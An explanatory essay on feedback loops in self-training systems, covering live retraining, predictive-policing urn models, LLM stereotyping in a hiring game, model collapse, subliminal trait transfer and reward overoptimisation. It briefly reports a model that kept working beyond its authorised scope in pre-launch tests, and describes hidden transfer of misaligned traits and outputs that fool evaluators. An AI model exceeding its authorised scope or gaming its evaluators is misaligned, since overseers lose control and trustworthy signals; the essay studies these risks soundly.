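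Researchers are trying to make models learn more from each interaction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that compares a model's original answer with the one it would have given had it already seen the user's next message. Training on this difference improved instruction-following on standard benchmarks. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that extracts lessons from deployment records, trains them into the model's weights and redeploys the model to collect more. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, aim to let deployed agents learn from fewer examples. If such methods work at scale, products with far less traffic than Cursor's could run learning cycles of a few hours. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* warns that a single message may not justify a lasting change, and a model that learns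 more from each message would also learn more from misleading ones.

In simulated training, Cursor keeps its processors busy by running new sessions while it updates the weights, which means the model learns from slightly outdated behaviour. Live training uses fresh data from the current checkpoint, and Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that this leaves processors idle for long periods. Moving the new weights accounts for only a small part of the delay. The full model takes up about a terabyte, but Cursor and its infrastructure supplier, Fireworks, send only the changes, which usually takes under a minute, and then pause the servers for perhaps 30 seconds to install them.

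Testing takes time, and a company could shorten it only by accepting more risk. Unlike a failed simulation, which wastes some computing, a bad live update gives real users a worse product. New training can also overwrite what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so testing only the new skill isn't enough. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes a Google prototype, Hope, designed to reduce this problem by letting some parts change quickly and others slowly. In the same article, Gabe Goodhart of IBM cautions that people trust today's models partly because their weights stay fixed.

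Testing can delay or stop the release of a new generation of models. According to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, after tests in which the model continued with tasks beyond its authorised scope. Google at first restricted Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers, though PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the company later opened the model to the public.

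Live retraining may slow down as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on such agents only every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits. Cassano said Cursor was shortening the cycle for now but would eventually have to lengthen it again. If an agent works for eight hours before anyone sees the result, a five-hour retraining cycle cannot include that result. A company could keep the faster pace by training only on shorter jobs, but the model would then learn nothing from the long ones.

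## What happens when a learner's decisions determine which data it sees?

In selective observation, a learner's decisions determine which outcomes enter its data. Examples are a coding agent trained only on short jobs and a bank that sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts. Pagan and colleagues call selective observation the ML model loop, and point out that the loop does not arise if the outcome reaches the training data regardless of the decision.

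Suppose a lender accepts a group of applicants if it estimates that at least 80% of them will repay. If it estimates 90% when the true rate is 70%, it makes the loans, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate. If it estimates 70% when the true rate is 90%, it makes no loans, and the estimate stays at 70%. The overestimate has a gain below 1, so it shrinks, while the underestimate has a gain of exactly 1, so it stays the same size. Retraining more often doesn't help, because the lender still has no loans to this group to learn from.

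### The urn model of police patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical model of police patrols. The model has one officer, two districts and an urn in which each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other district add no balls that day because no officer is there to record them. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model leaves out any effect of patrols on crime.

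Suppose two districts have equal crime and start with one ball each, and the officer finds a crime on every patrol. A lower rate would only add days on which nothing changes. The first patrol is equally likely to go to either district. If it goes to A, A then has two of the three balls and gets the second patrol with probability 2/3. If A gets that one too, it gets the third with probability 3/4. The chance that the first three patrols all go to the same district is 2 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the officer tossed a fair coin each day.

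A's share of patrols eventually settles at a random level. If the urn starts with r red and k black balls, that level follows a Beta(r, k) distribution. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, the long-run share averages 60% and has a standard deviation of about 5 points, although the right share is 50%.

In the gain model, the initial bias survives because the gain is 1. Suppose a of the n records come from A, so A's share is x = a/n. The next record comes from A with probability x, so A's expected share afterwards is (a + x)/(n + 1), which equals x. A ten-point bias in the old records therefore stays at ten points on average.

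This changes if there is even a small real difference between the districts. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B should then get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. In the table below, each district starts with 100 records and there are 1,000 patrols per round, with chance averaged out.

| Round | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Total records, A | Total records, B | B's share of records |
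|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 150 | 155 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 492 | 508 | 199 | 211 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 486 | 514 | 248 | 267 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 481 | 519 | 296 | 325 | 52.3% |
| 5 | 477 | 523 | 344 | 382 | 52.7% |

B's share passes the correct value in the fifth round and keeps rising. However the patrols are split, B's records grow 1.1 times as fast as A's in percentage terms, so no split between the two can last. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols.

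The proof gives no timescale, and in this example the process is very slow. The growth rates imply that when A's records have multiplied by some factor, B's have multiplied by roughly that factor raised to the power 1.1. B's share is about 59% when the two districts have 10,000 records between them and 69% when they have a million, but it doesn't reach 90% until they have about 3.5 trillion.

Old records cause the delay because, as they accumulate, each new one makes less difference to the total. A system that discards old records moves faster. Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, using data from the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share approached 100%.

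Police also hear about crime from residents, whose calls come from both districts wherever the officer is. If calls and patrol discoveries count equally, A's share of the records settles at

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

where λ* is A's true share of crime and κ is the weighted rate of reports from both districts divided by the weighted difference between their discovery rates. In the 10% and 11% example, κ = 0.105/0.005 = 21 and λ* = 0.476, which gives A 46.4% and B 53.6%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports weaken the loop without removing it. That is true, but here the reports cut the final error from almost 48 percentage points to 1.2. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally readily, which they may not.

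### What the Oakland and Los Angeles studies tested

The Oakland data came from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016), which the AI Incident Database reprints. They ran the city's police records of drug crime through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police forces. The algorithm assumes that each crime raises the risk of more crimes nearby, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. For every day of 2011, they recorded which parts of the city the algorithm would have selected for extra patrols.

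For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of Oakland. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups had similar estimated rates of drug use.

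That disparity came from the historical records and involved no feedback. Lum and Isaac tested the loop separately by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and feeding the extra records back in. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the others then widened. But the 20% was an assumption, and crimes elsewhere stayed in the data, so the algorithm received more information about unpatrolled areas than it would in the urn model.

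Nobody was policing Oakland this way, and The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked, Lum answers the objections that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, so she thinks home addresses are a reasonable guide to where drug crime happens. The feedback result doesn't depend on those addresses.

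A field trial in Los Angeles found no sign of the effect. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom had helped develop PredPol's algorithm, report the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* On each day of the trial, officers in three police divisions received a map of 20 small target areas. Either the algorithm or a human analyst chose the areas, and which of them did so was decided at random each day. The ethnic make-up of those arrested didn't differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. There were about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but recorded crime was also roughly twice as high there.

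This algorithm used data on burglaries and car crime, which victims mostly report themselves, so its data depended much less on where officers went. The trial also compared single days within the same divisions, so any bias that built up slowly in the shared crime records would have affected both kinds of map and would not have shown up in the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be warranted if such a system uses data on arrests, or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

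### The hot stove effect

The lender in the first example started out wrong, but bad luck can also give a wrong estimate to a learner that starts with no bias. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

Suppose a learner can choose a safe option that always pays 5 or a risky one that pays 0 or 12 with equal probability, averaging 6. It tries the risky one first and stays with it only while its average so far is above 5. Half of learners get 0 on the first try and never go back. Others give up later after a run of zeros. The learners observe their payoffs accurately and average them correctly, yet most end up rating the better option as worse. An observer might attribute this to a dislike of risk, the kind of explanation Denrell and March set out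 to replace.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that still choose an option they think inferior, but less often. An estimate that is too high leads to many new trials, which soon correct it, while one that is too low leads to few and so lasts longer. As a result, more of the errors remaining at any moment are underestimates than overestimates.

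### Language models that invent group differences

Psychologists have used the same mechanism to explain stereotypes. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) argued in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can form false beliefs about groups by sensibly repeating choices that worked. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hiring game from this research.

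The model acts as a consultant in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds it sees a vacancy, such as doctor or janitor, and one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It picks one applicant and learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this. Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each model and type of prompt.

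They sorted the jobs into four classes and measured how unevenly each group was spread across them:

stratification = 2 − average entropy of the groups' job distributions, in bits

A score of 0 means every group is spread evenly across the classes, and 2 means each group works in only one class. A group split equally between two classes would score 1.

| Who chose | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
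| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Leading models of 2025, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because about ten hires per group rarely divide evenly. The groups that ended up in each class varied between runs about as much as they did with human players, so the models mostly learned these preferences during the game rather than recalling them from training. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) cite the result in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* as a reason why cleaner training data won't be enough. The result supports this claim because no training data could have contained a real difference between these groups.

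Newer and larger models stratified more than older, smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's stratification score was over eight times Claude 3 Haiku's when both answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, which is harmful when those results are noise. Models also reacted to failed hires. Tech Brew describes one that, after being told a hire had been a poor doctor, stopped hiring people from that person's group as doctors and hired them as janitors instead.

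The game doesn't penalise this mistake. Every choice has a 90% chance of success, so any way of choosing earns an average of 36 points out of 40, and the model gains nothing by looking further. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, early choices usually failed and most models spread their hires more widely. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but only 0.31 when it reasoned first. When success rates varied by job from 6% to 87%, based on GPT-4o's own estimates, GPT-4o scored 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first. The experiment shows that the bias appears within 40 decisions, but a final score doesn't measure how much the bias grows with each decision.

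### Learners that choose their own practice

A self-optimising learner may also choose what to practise. A coding agent might, for example, try each new kind of task four times and drop any kind on which it always fails. If its true success rate on a kind of task is 30%, it has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of failing all four times and dropping a kind of task it could have learned. With 16 attempts, that chance falls to 0.3%, but the trials take four times as much compute.

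This is worse than the lender's position, because refused applicants don't become less creditworthy while the lender ignores them. The agent gets better at whatever it practises, so the tasks it neglects look less and less attractive by comparison, as in the competency trap. If the agent has also rewritten its rule for selecting training examples, later versions inherit the gap. Pu and colleagues list biased allocation from adaptive exploration among the risks of self-improving systems and warn that changes to how a system selects its experience could reinforce such behaviour. The hiring game supports the first half of the argument, but the step from there to a widening gap in skill is still an inference.

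### Exploring at random, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to make some decisions at random. If the lender approves 36 randomly chosen applicants from a group it normally refuses, and the true repayment rate is 90%, its estimate will typically be within about 5 points of the truth. If the true rate is only 70%, about 11 of the 36 will default, which hurts them as well as the lender. Similarly, random patrols take officers away from places with more crime, and a deployed assistant that explores gives some users answers it predicts will be worse.

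Random decisions also do little to reduce bias if the learner adds the results to its old data. Suppose one patrol in ten goes to a random district and the rest follow the urn. If crime rates are equal, new records then carry 90% of the existing bias. Because they join a large stock of old records, the bias halves only when the total number of records has grown about a thousandfold (2¹⁰). The police would learn much faster by estimating crime from the random patrols alone.

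The randomness has to affect the decision itself. Wu and colleagues made four models' choice of words more random by raising their temperature setting to 1.5, but stratification fell significantly in only one. A bonus for variety worked far better. The first hire from a group in a given class of jobs earned an extra point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Almost every model then stratified less than random assignment would, whereas general appeals to fairness had weaker effects. But where groups really differ in their success at a job, for instance because of education, the bonus rewards the model for making worse hires.

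### Reweighting, and why it needs some data to weight

The other remedy corrects the data after collection by dividing each observation by the probability of collecting it. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Suppose districts A and B have the same 10% crime rate, but A gets 90% of 1,000 patrols. The officers record about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing by the patrol probabilities gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100, which correctly shows the districts as equal.

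Ensign and colleagues instead used a version that discards records. It drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B, leaving about nine from each. In simulations of a year of patrols, they applied this filter to PredPol's inputs without changing the algorithm. The predictions then fluctuated around the correct shares.

In this example, the filter throws away 82 of the 100 records. Weighting keeps them all but makes the rarer ones count for more, so chance has more effect on the estimates. The estimate is 100 give or take 10 for A, and 100 give or take 30 for B. If B got only 1% of the patrols, its margin would be about 95. Weighting corrects only for where officers went, so if they write up minor offences in one district and ignore them in the other, the weighted figures will still be wrong.

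Reweighting fails completely when an observation has zero probability of being recorded, because there is no record to weight. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed credit score will have the same data whether 10% or 90% of those people would have repaid. It can extrapolate from applicants just above the cut-off, but the answer then depends on its inductive bias. For reweighting to work, the lender has to give every applicant some chance of approval before it collects the data. A minimum chance of 5% would cap the weights at 1/0.05 = 20, but the lender would have to grant one in twenty of the loans it expects to lose money on.

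## What happens when a learner trains on its own outputs?

A model that trains on its own outputs learns from data it generated, whereas the lender learned from real repayments, though from too few people. Developers do this deliberately when they use one model to write training data for the next, and accidentally when they collect web pages that an earlier model helped write. Such training can erase rare cases, enlarge a skew already in the data, or pass on a trait that isn't visible in the data. These effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

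### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse is the loss of rare patterns, and later of quality, in models that train repeatedly on model-generated data. It can happen even if each model learns perfectly. If a model reproduces word frequencies exactly and writes 1,000 words for its successor to learn from, a word with a frequency of one in a thousand has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing. The successor then gives that word a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. The word might instead appear two or more times, which keeps its average share unchanged, but a later model can still lose it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) shows that such a chain of models always ends with a single word repeated forever.

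A bell curve loses its tails in a similar way. Suppose a model describes people's heights by a mean and a variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. It generates n heights, and the next model fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean misses the true one by chance, with an expected squared error of σ²/n, and measuring from it makes the average squared distance smaller by the same amount. Therefore

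E[new variance] = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

and after t generations the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 generations. Even this average is flattering, because a few chains that stay wide pull it up. The median chain keeps only about 13%.

Multiplying each variance estimate by n/(n − 1) corrects the shrinkage. Shumailov and colleagues use this correction in their theorem, and the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original, so random percentage changes that average zero still reduce the variance over time.

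In the gain model, b is the average percentage of its variance that the uncorrected chain has lost. With n = 100, the gain g is 0.99 and each cycle adds s = 1 point. Although the gain is below 1, the loss settles at s/(1 − g) = 100 points, which is all of the variance.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that when a Gaussian is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its spread falls to roughly zero after about n generations, where n is the number of samples drawn in each generation. For text, the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. A word that occurred five times could therefore disappear within a few generations, while one that occurred a million times would last far longer.

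Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They trained it on real articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next generation only on those continuations. Quality declined over the generations. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails when given a passage about medieval church towers. When the team mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

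The models generated these continuations by beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead of sampling. Beam search therefore probably removed some of the rare text, in addition to the chance losses described in the theory. Later generations also produced text that the original model would never have written, so the chain was adding errors while it lost variety.

### Whether keeping the old data is enough

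In those calculations, each generation's data replace the previous generation's, but in practice the older data remain available after a model is trained. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to them. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, and each generation wrote a new collection as large as the original. Errors on the original kind of story increased when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when they were trained on a collection that grew to the same size but was entirely model-written.

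They also derived the result for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship. If c is the error of the first model, which learns from real data alone, the error of the nth model is

replacing: c·n

accumulating: c·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which stays below c·π²/6 ≈ 1.64c

When data accumulate, the ith generation supplies only 1/i of the training data, so its random errors are scaled by 1/i and their contribution to the squared error by 1/i². After 100 generations, replacing the old data each time multiplies the squared error by 100, while accumulating data multiplies it by about 1.63.

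Rare cases can still disappear when average error is bounded. In an experiment with images of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline, but errors still rose gradually. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The children's stories were an easier test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the "original" stories, at a kindergarten reading level, so the stories probably contained few rare patterns to lose.

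*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that collapse generally persists unless the model-written share of the training data shrinks to almost nothing, and that larger models can be affected more. Part of this conflict comes from differing definitions. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. An error that rises by 64% and then stops rising counts as collapse if the definition includes any increase, but not if it requires unlimited growth.

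Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the accumulation study, don't expect average quality to fall catastrophically in models trained on the web, but they do expect those models to lose rare cases. They can't say how many or how quickly. They also calculate that total collapse, where only one outcome is left, would take trillions of generations in the word-frequency example with a realistic amount of text. The word that occurred five times could still disappear long before then.

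Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that training each new model on the original data plus all earlier models' outputs can keep it close to the truth, even as the share of real data approaches zero. Their proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to changes in its parameters, among other conditions. They think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. They also construct cases without such conditions where the first model is excellent but the second can be badly wrong, even though the original data are still in the training set.

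Two papers differ in emphasis on how much human data a loop needs to avoid collapse. For Gaussians, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that any fixed share above zero is enough, as is a share that shrinks slowly to zero, although the estimates approach the truth more slowly when the share is small. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that the effective amount needed is greater than earlier work implied. The source of the synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's outputs without collapsing if the other model gets its information from stable sources.

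The case for accumulation applies better to web training than to live retraining. Cursor updates Composer on fresh data from the current checkpoint, which is closer to replacing old data than adding to it. But the fresh data include real users' reactions, so the model still gets information from outside. A learner that trained only on its latest outputs would have neither old data nor user reactions. If each cycle took five hours, it would go through 100 generations in about 21 days.

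### How a skew grows

A model can also exaggerate whichever label is most common, as the classifier that labelled every ambiguous photograph "nurse" did. Suppose human labellers have marked 60% of a set of equally ambiguous cooking pictures "woman" and 40% "man". A model that always answers "woman" will be right 60% of the time, while one that randomly answers "woman" 60% of the time and "man" 40% of the time will be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who selects models for accuracy alone would therefore choose the first model, which increases the share labelled "woman" from 60% to 100%.

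Many language models fall between these extremes. Their temperature setting controls how strongly they favour likely answers. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, become 2.25, and the model answers "woman" 69% of the time. The table shows the share of "woman" labels when each round's data replace the previous round's.

| How the model answers | All new labels from the model | Half the new labels from people |
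|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its data | 60% on average | 60% on average |
| With the odds squared | 69%, 84%, 96%, 99.8%, then towards 100% | 65%, 68%, 71%, 73%, then towards 75% |
| Always the likelier answer | 100% from the first round | 80% from the first round |

Each round of training squares the odds of the more common answer, which doubles their logarithm, so without human labels the bias keeps growing. With human labels, that answer's share stops growing at 75%, but the skew remains. If the learner instead gives answers in proportion to their shares of the training data, each share stays the same on average, which is what calibration means here, but a rare answer can still disappear by chance.

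When people supply half the labels, Taori and Hashimoto's bound, δ(m + k)/m, equals 2δ, where δ is the most skew the model adds to its data. The squared-odds model adds at most 15 points to any starting proportion, so its answers can end up no more than 30 points from the human labels. They reach that limit when 60% of the human labels are "woman", because the combined data then settle at 75% "woman", and the model trained on them gives that answer 90% of the time.

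In the first round, though, this model adds only 9 points. A developer who used that figure for δ would predict a limit of 18 points instead of 30. Taori and Hashimoto also estimated δ from the first model in their experiments, and they point out that this underestimates it. The bound also assumes that people keep supplying labels, that the mix of pictures doesn't change, and that δ doesn't grow as the data accumulate.

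One experiment tested the feedback loop on photographs of everyday activities. In activities where people had labelled about 70% of the figures female, the first model labelled 90% female. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when models supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. Most of the amplification therefore happened before any feedback, and the loop added at most 7 points. In activities with a male majority, the female share fell, so an overall count of men and women could look balanced while both stereotypes grew stronger.

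Bias barely grew in other loops. In one, half the pictures showed dogs and models supplied four fifths of the new labels, but the surplus of "dog" answers grew by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds. The classifier had a small δ because its answers roughly matched the proportions in its data, and it became more accurate overall as the data grew.

For text, the decoding method made a large difference to how much amplification occurred. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks, a sign of repetitive output in their test. Over 13 rounds, the average per output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded their estimated bound, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with a method close to random sampling. Gerstgrasser and colleagues likewise found that errors rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. A learner that keeps only the outputs it scores highly may narrow its data in a similar way.

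Restoring calibration can make a model much worse at predicting new text. Taori and Hashimoto trained the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data and reproduced the proportions in that data more closely. The final count of quotation marks fell to 0.8, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 32 to 599 on new text.

### Drift towards the learner's own preferences

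A learner's inductive bias can pull the data in a direction that the original data never favoured. Researchers study this through iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous one's output, as children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) summarises Griffiths and Kalish's (2007) result that information passed along such a chain eventually mirrors the learners' minds.

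The result concerns Bayesian learners, which give each possible explanation a probability, called its prior, before they see any data. Suppose there are two possible languages, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior of 70%. Speakers of A say "a" 80% of the time and "b" otherwise, while speakers of B do the reverse. Each learner hears one word, updates the probabilities and picks a language at random with those probabilities. After "a", the probability of A is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 90%, and after "b" it is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37%.

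If the first speaker uses B, the next learner picks A with probability 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 48%. Over the following generations, this rises to 63%, 68% and 69%, then levels off at 70%. A chain that starts with A also ends at 70%. The distance from the prior shrinks to about a third of its previous size in each generation, so if the original language was B, the error grows until the learners' choices reflect only the prior. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, explain that the chain works like a Gibbs sampler, a statistical procedure that here would alternately draw a language to fit the words and words to fit the language.

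Learners that always pick the more likely language can also exaggerate the prior. If language A has a prior probability of 85%, it still has a probability of 59% after a learner hears "b". Every learner therefore picks A whatever it hears, and language B disappears in one generation.

In a language model, inductive bias acts as the prior. Ren and colleagues applied iterated learning to language models in 2024, giving each model the previous one's output as examples in its prompt. According to *Shaping Shared Languages*, subtle biases gradually grew. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the approach to training that changes the weights, with 50,000 passages per generation. It links the drift to built-in preferences, such as for frequent words and simple patterns. Passing on more text makes each learner rely less on its prior, which slows the amplification but doesn't eliminate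 it.

Neural networks can show the same pattern, even though they aren't perfect Bayesians. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) with 300 generations of ten small networks each. The networks learned quantifiers such as "more than three", which stay true as the number rises, slightly more easily than less regular ones. The chain started from random meanings and came to produce regular ones.

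The drift can be useful if the learner's preferences suit the task. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of simplified networks can settle on well-structured data instead of degrading. Chazelle and Wang found that a chain can keep learning successfully if each generation trains on slightly more examples than the last. Like accumulated data, the extra examples limit how much each new generation can lose.

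### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In all these cases, someone could in principle find the problem by counting words or labels. Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in 2025, is harder to detect. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), they gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and then had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the preference, and broadly misaligned behaviour could spread the same way.

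*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a teacher model that is instructed to be obsessed with cats and then continues number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on the continuations may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal. The transfer doesn't always happen, but Cloud and colleagues found that it happened reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

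Their explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A toy model with two weights, a and b, both initially zero, shows how this could work. Its number sequences depend on a + b, and its preference for owls equals a. The teacher has a = 1 and b = 0, so its preference for owls is 1. Training a student to copy the teacher's numbers must raise a + b to 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so it raises both weights to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although no training example mentioned them. In an unrelated model, the preference might depend on a weight that doesn't affect the number sequences, and the same training would leave it unchanged.

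If this student writes numbers for another fresh copy, a + b is still 1, so the copy also ends up with a = 0.5. The trait halves once and then persists, with a gain of 1. Real training is much noisier. The standard experiment also has only one teacher and one student, so it doesn't measure how a trait changes over many generations. But successive versions of a self-optimising learner would usually meet the shared-weights condition, because they tend to come from the same base model, as Composer 2 and 2.5 did.

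Researchers disagree about how strict that condition is. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots, and found that the effect didn't require the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. If that also holds for finished chatbots, using a different company's model as the teacher would be a weaker safeguard than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. If so, a system that retrains all its weights, as Composer does, might be less exposed.

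Filtering out mentions of owls can't remove the trait, because the data contains none. Testing the student only for the teacher's trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student's preference for something else, such as a related colour, can rise more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) presents a more direct check that compares the changes in the student's weights with directions that represent particular words in the base model. This check can identify an acquired trait without access to the data that carried it.

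## What happens when a learner is scored by itself or by an imperfect measure?

Most systems that train on their own outputs use only the ones that an evaluator scores highly. A good evaluator can offset the damage of self-training by removing mistakes before the next version learns from them. But if the evaluator consistently misses some kinds of mistakes, selection makes those mistakes more common.

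### How selection enlarges a flaw

Suppose a learner trains only on accepted answers and then reproduces their proportions exactly. Each round changes the odds of a wrong answer in this way:

new odds = old odds × (share of wrong answers accepted)/(share of right answers accepted)

This ratio acts as the loop gain, and it can differ from one kind of error to another.

In the example below, 80 of every 100 answers are right, 15 contain an obvious error and 5 contain a persuasive one. The evaluator accepts half of the right answers, a tenth of those with an obvious error and all of those with a persuasive one.

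| Rounds of training | Right | Obvious errors | Persuasive errors | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 46.5% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 54.1% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 0.6% | 19.9% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 66.6% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

Accuracy improves at first because the obvious errors disappear quickly. But the odds of a persuasive error double every round, and by the second round this increase has cancelled the improvement. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the learner was steadily improving.

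### Reward overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they took the "true" score from a large reward model, which is a model trained to predict such ratings. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised a language model against these proxies. Overoptimisation begins when the true score falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

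They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gain in true score, R, followed two curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. α measures the initial benefit of following the proxy, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors pull the true score down. Each method has its own α and β.

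For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling raises the true score most at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25 points, and the gain falls to zero by d = 5. Reaching the peak would take about 1,400 answers per question, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in the "true" score. Although the experiment is four years old and took that score from another model rather than from people, Chen, Wang and Qu still treat it as the standard account of what happens when a system optimises a learned proxy too hard. The curves imply that a developer should stop at the peak, but nobody can locate it from the proxy alone. Cursor's engineers, for instance, noticed through separate monitoring that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions.

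### When a learner marks its own work

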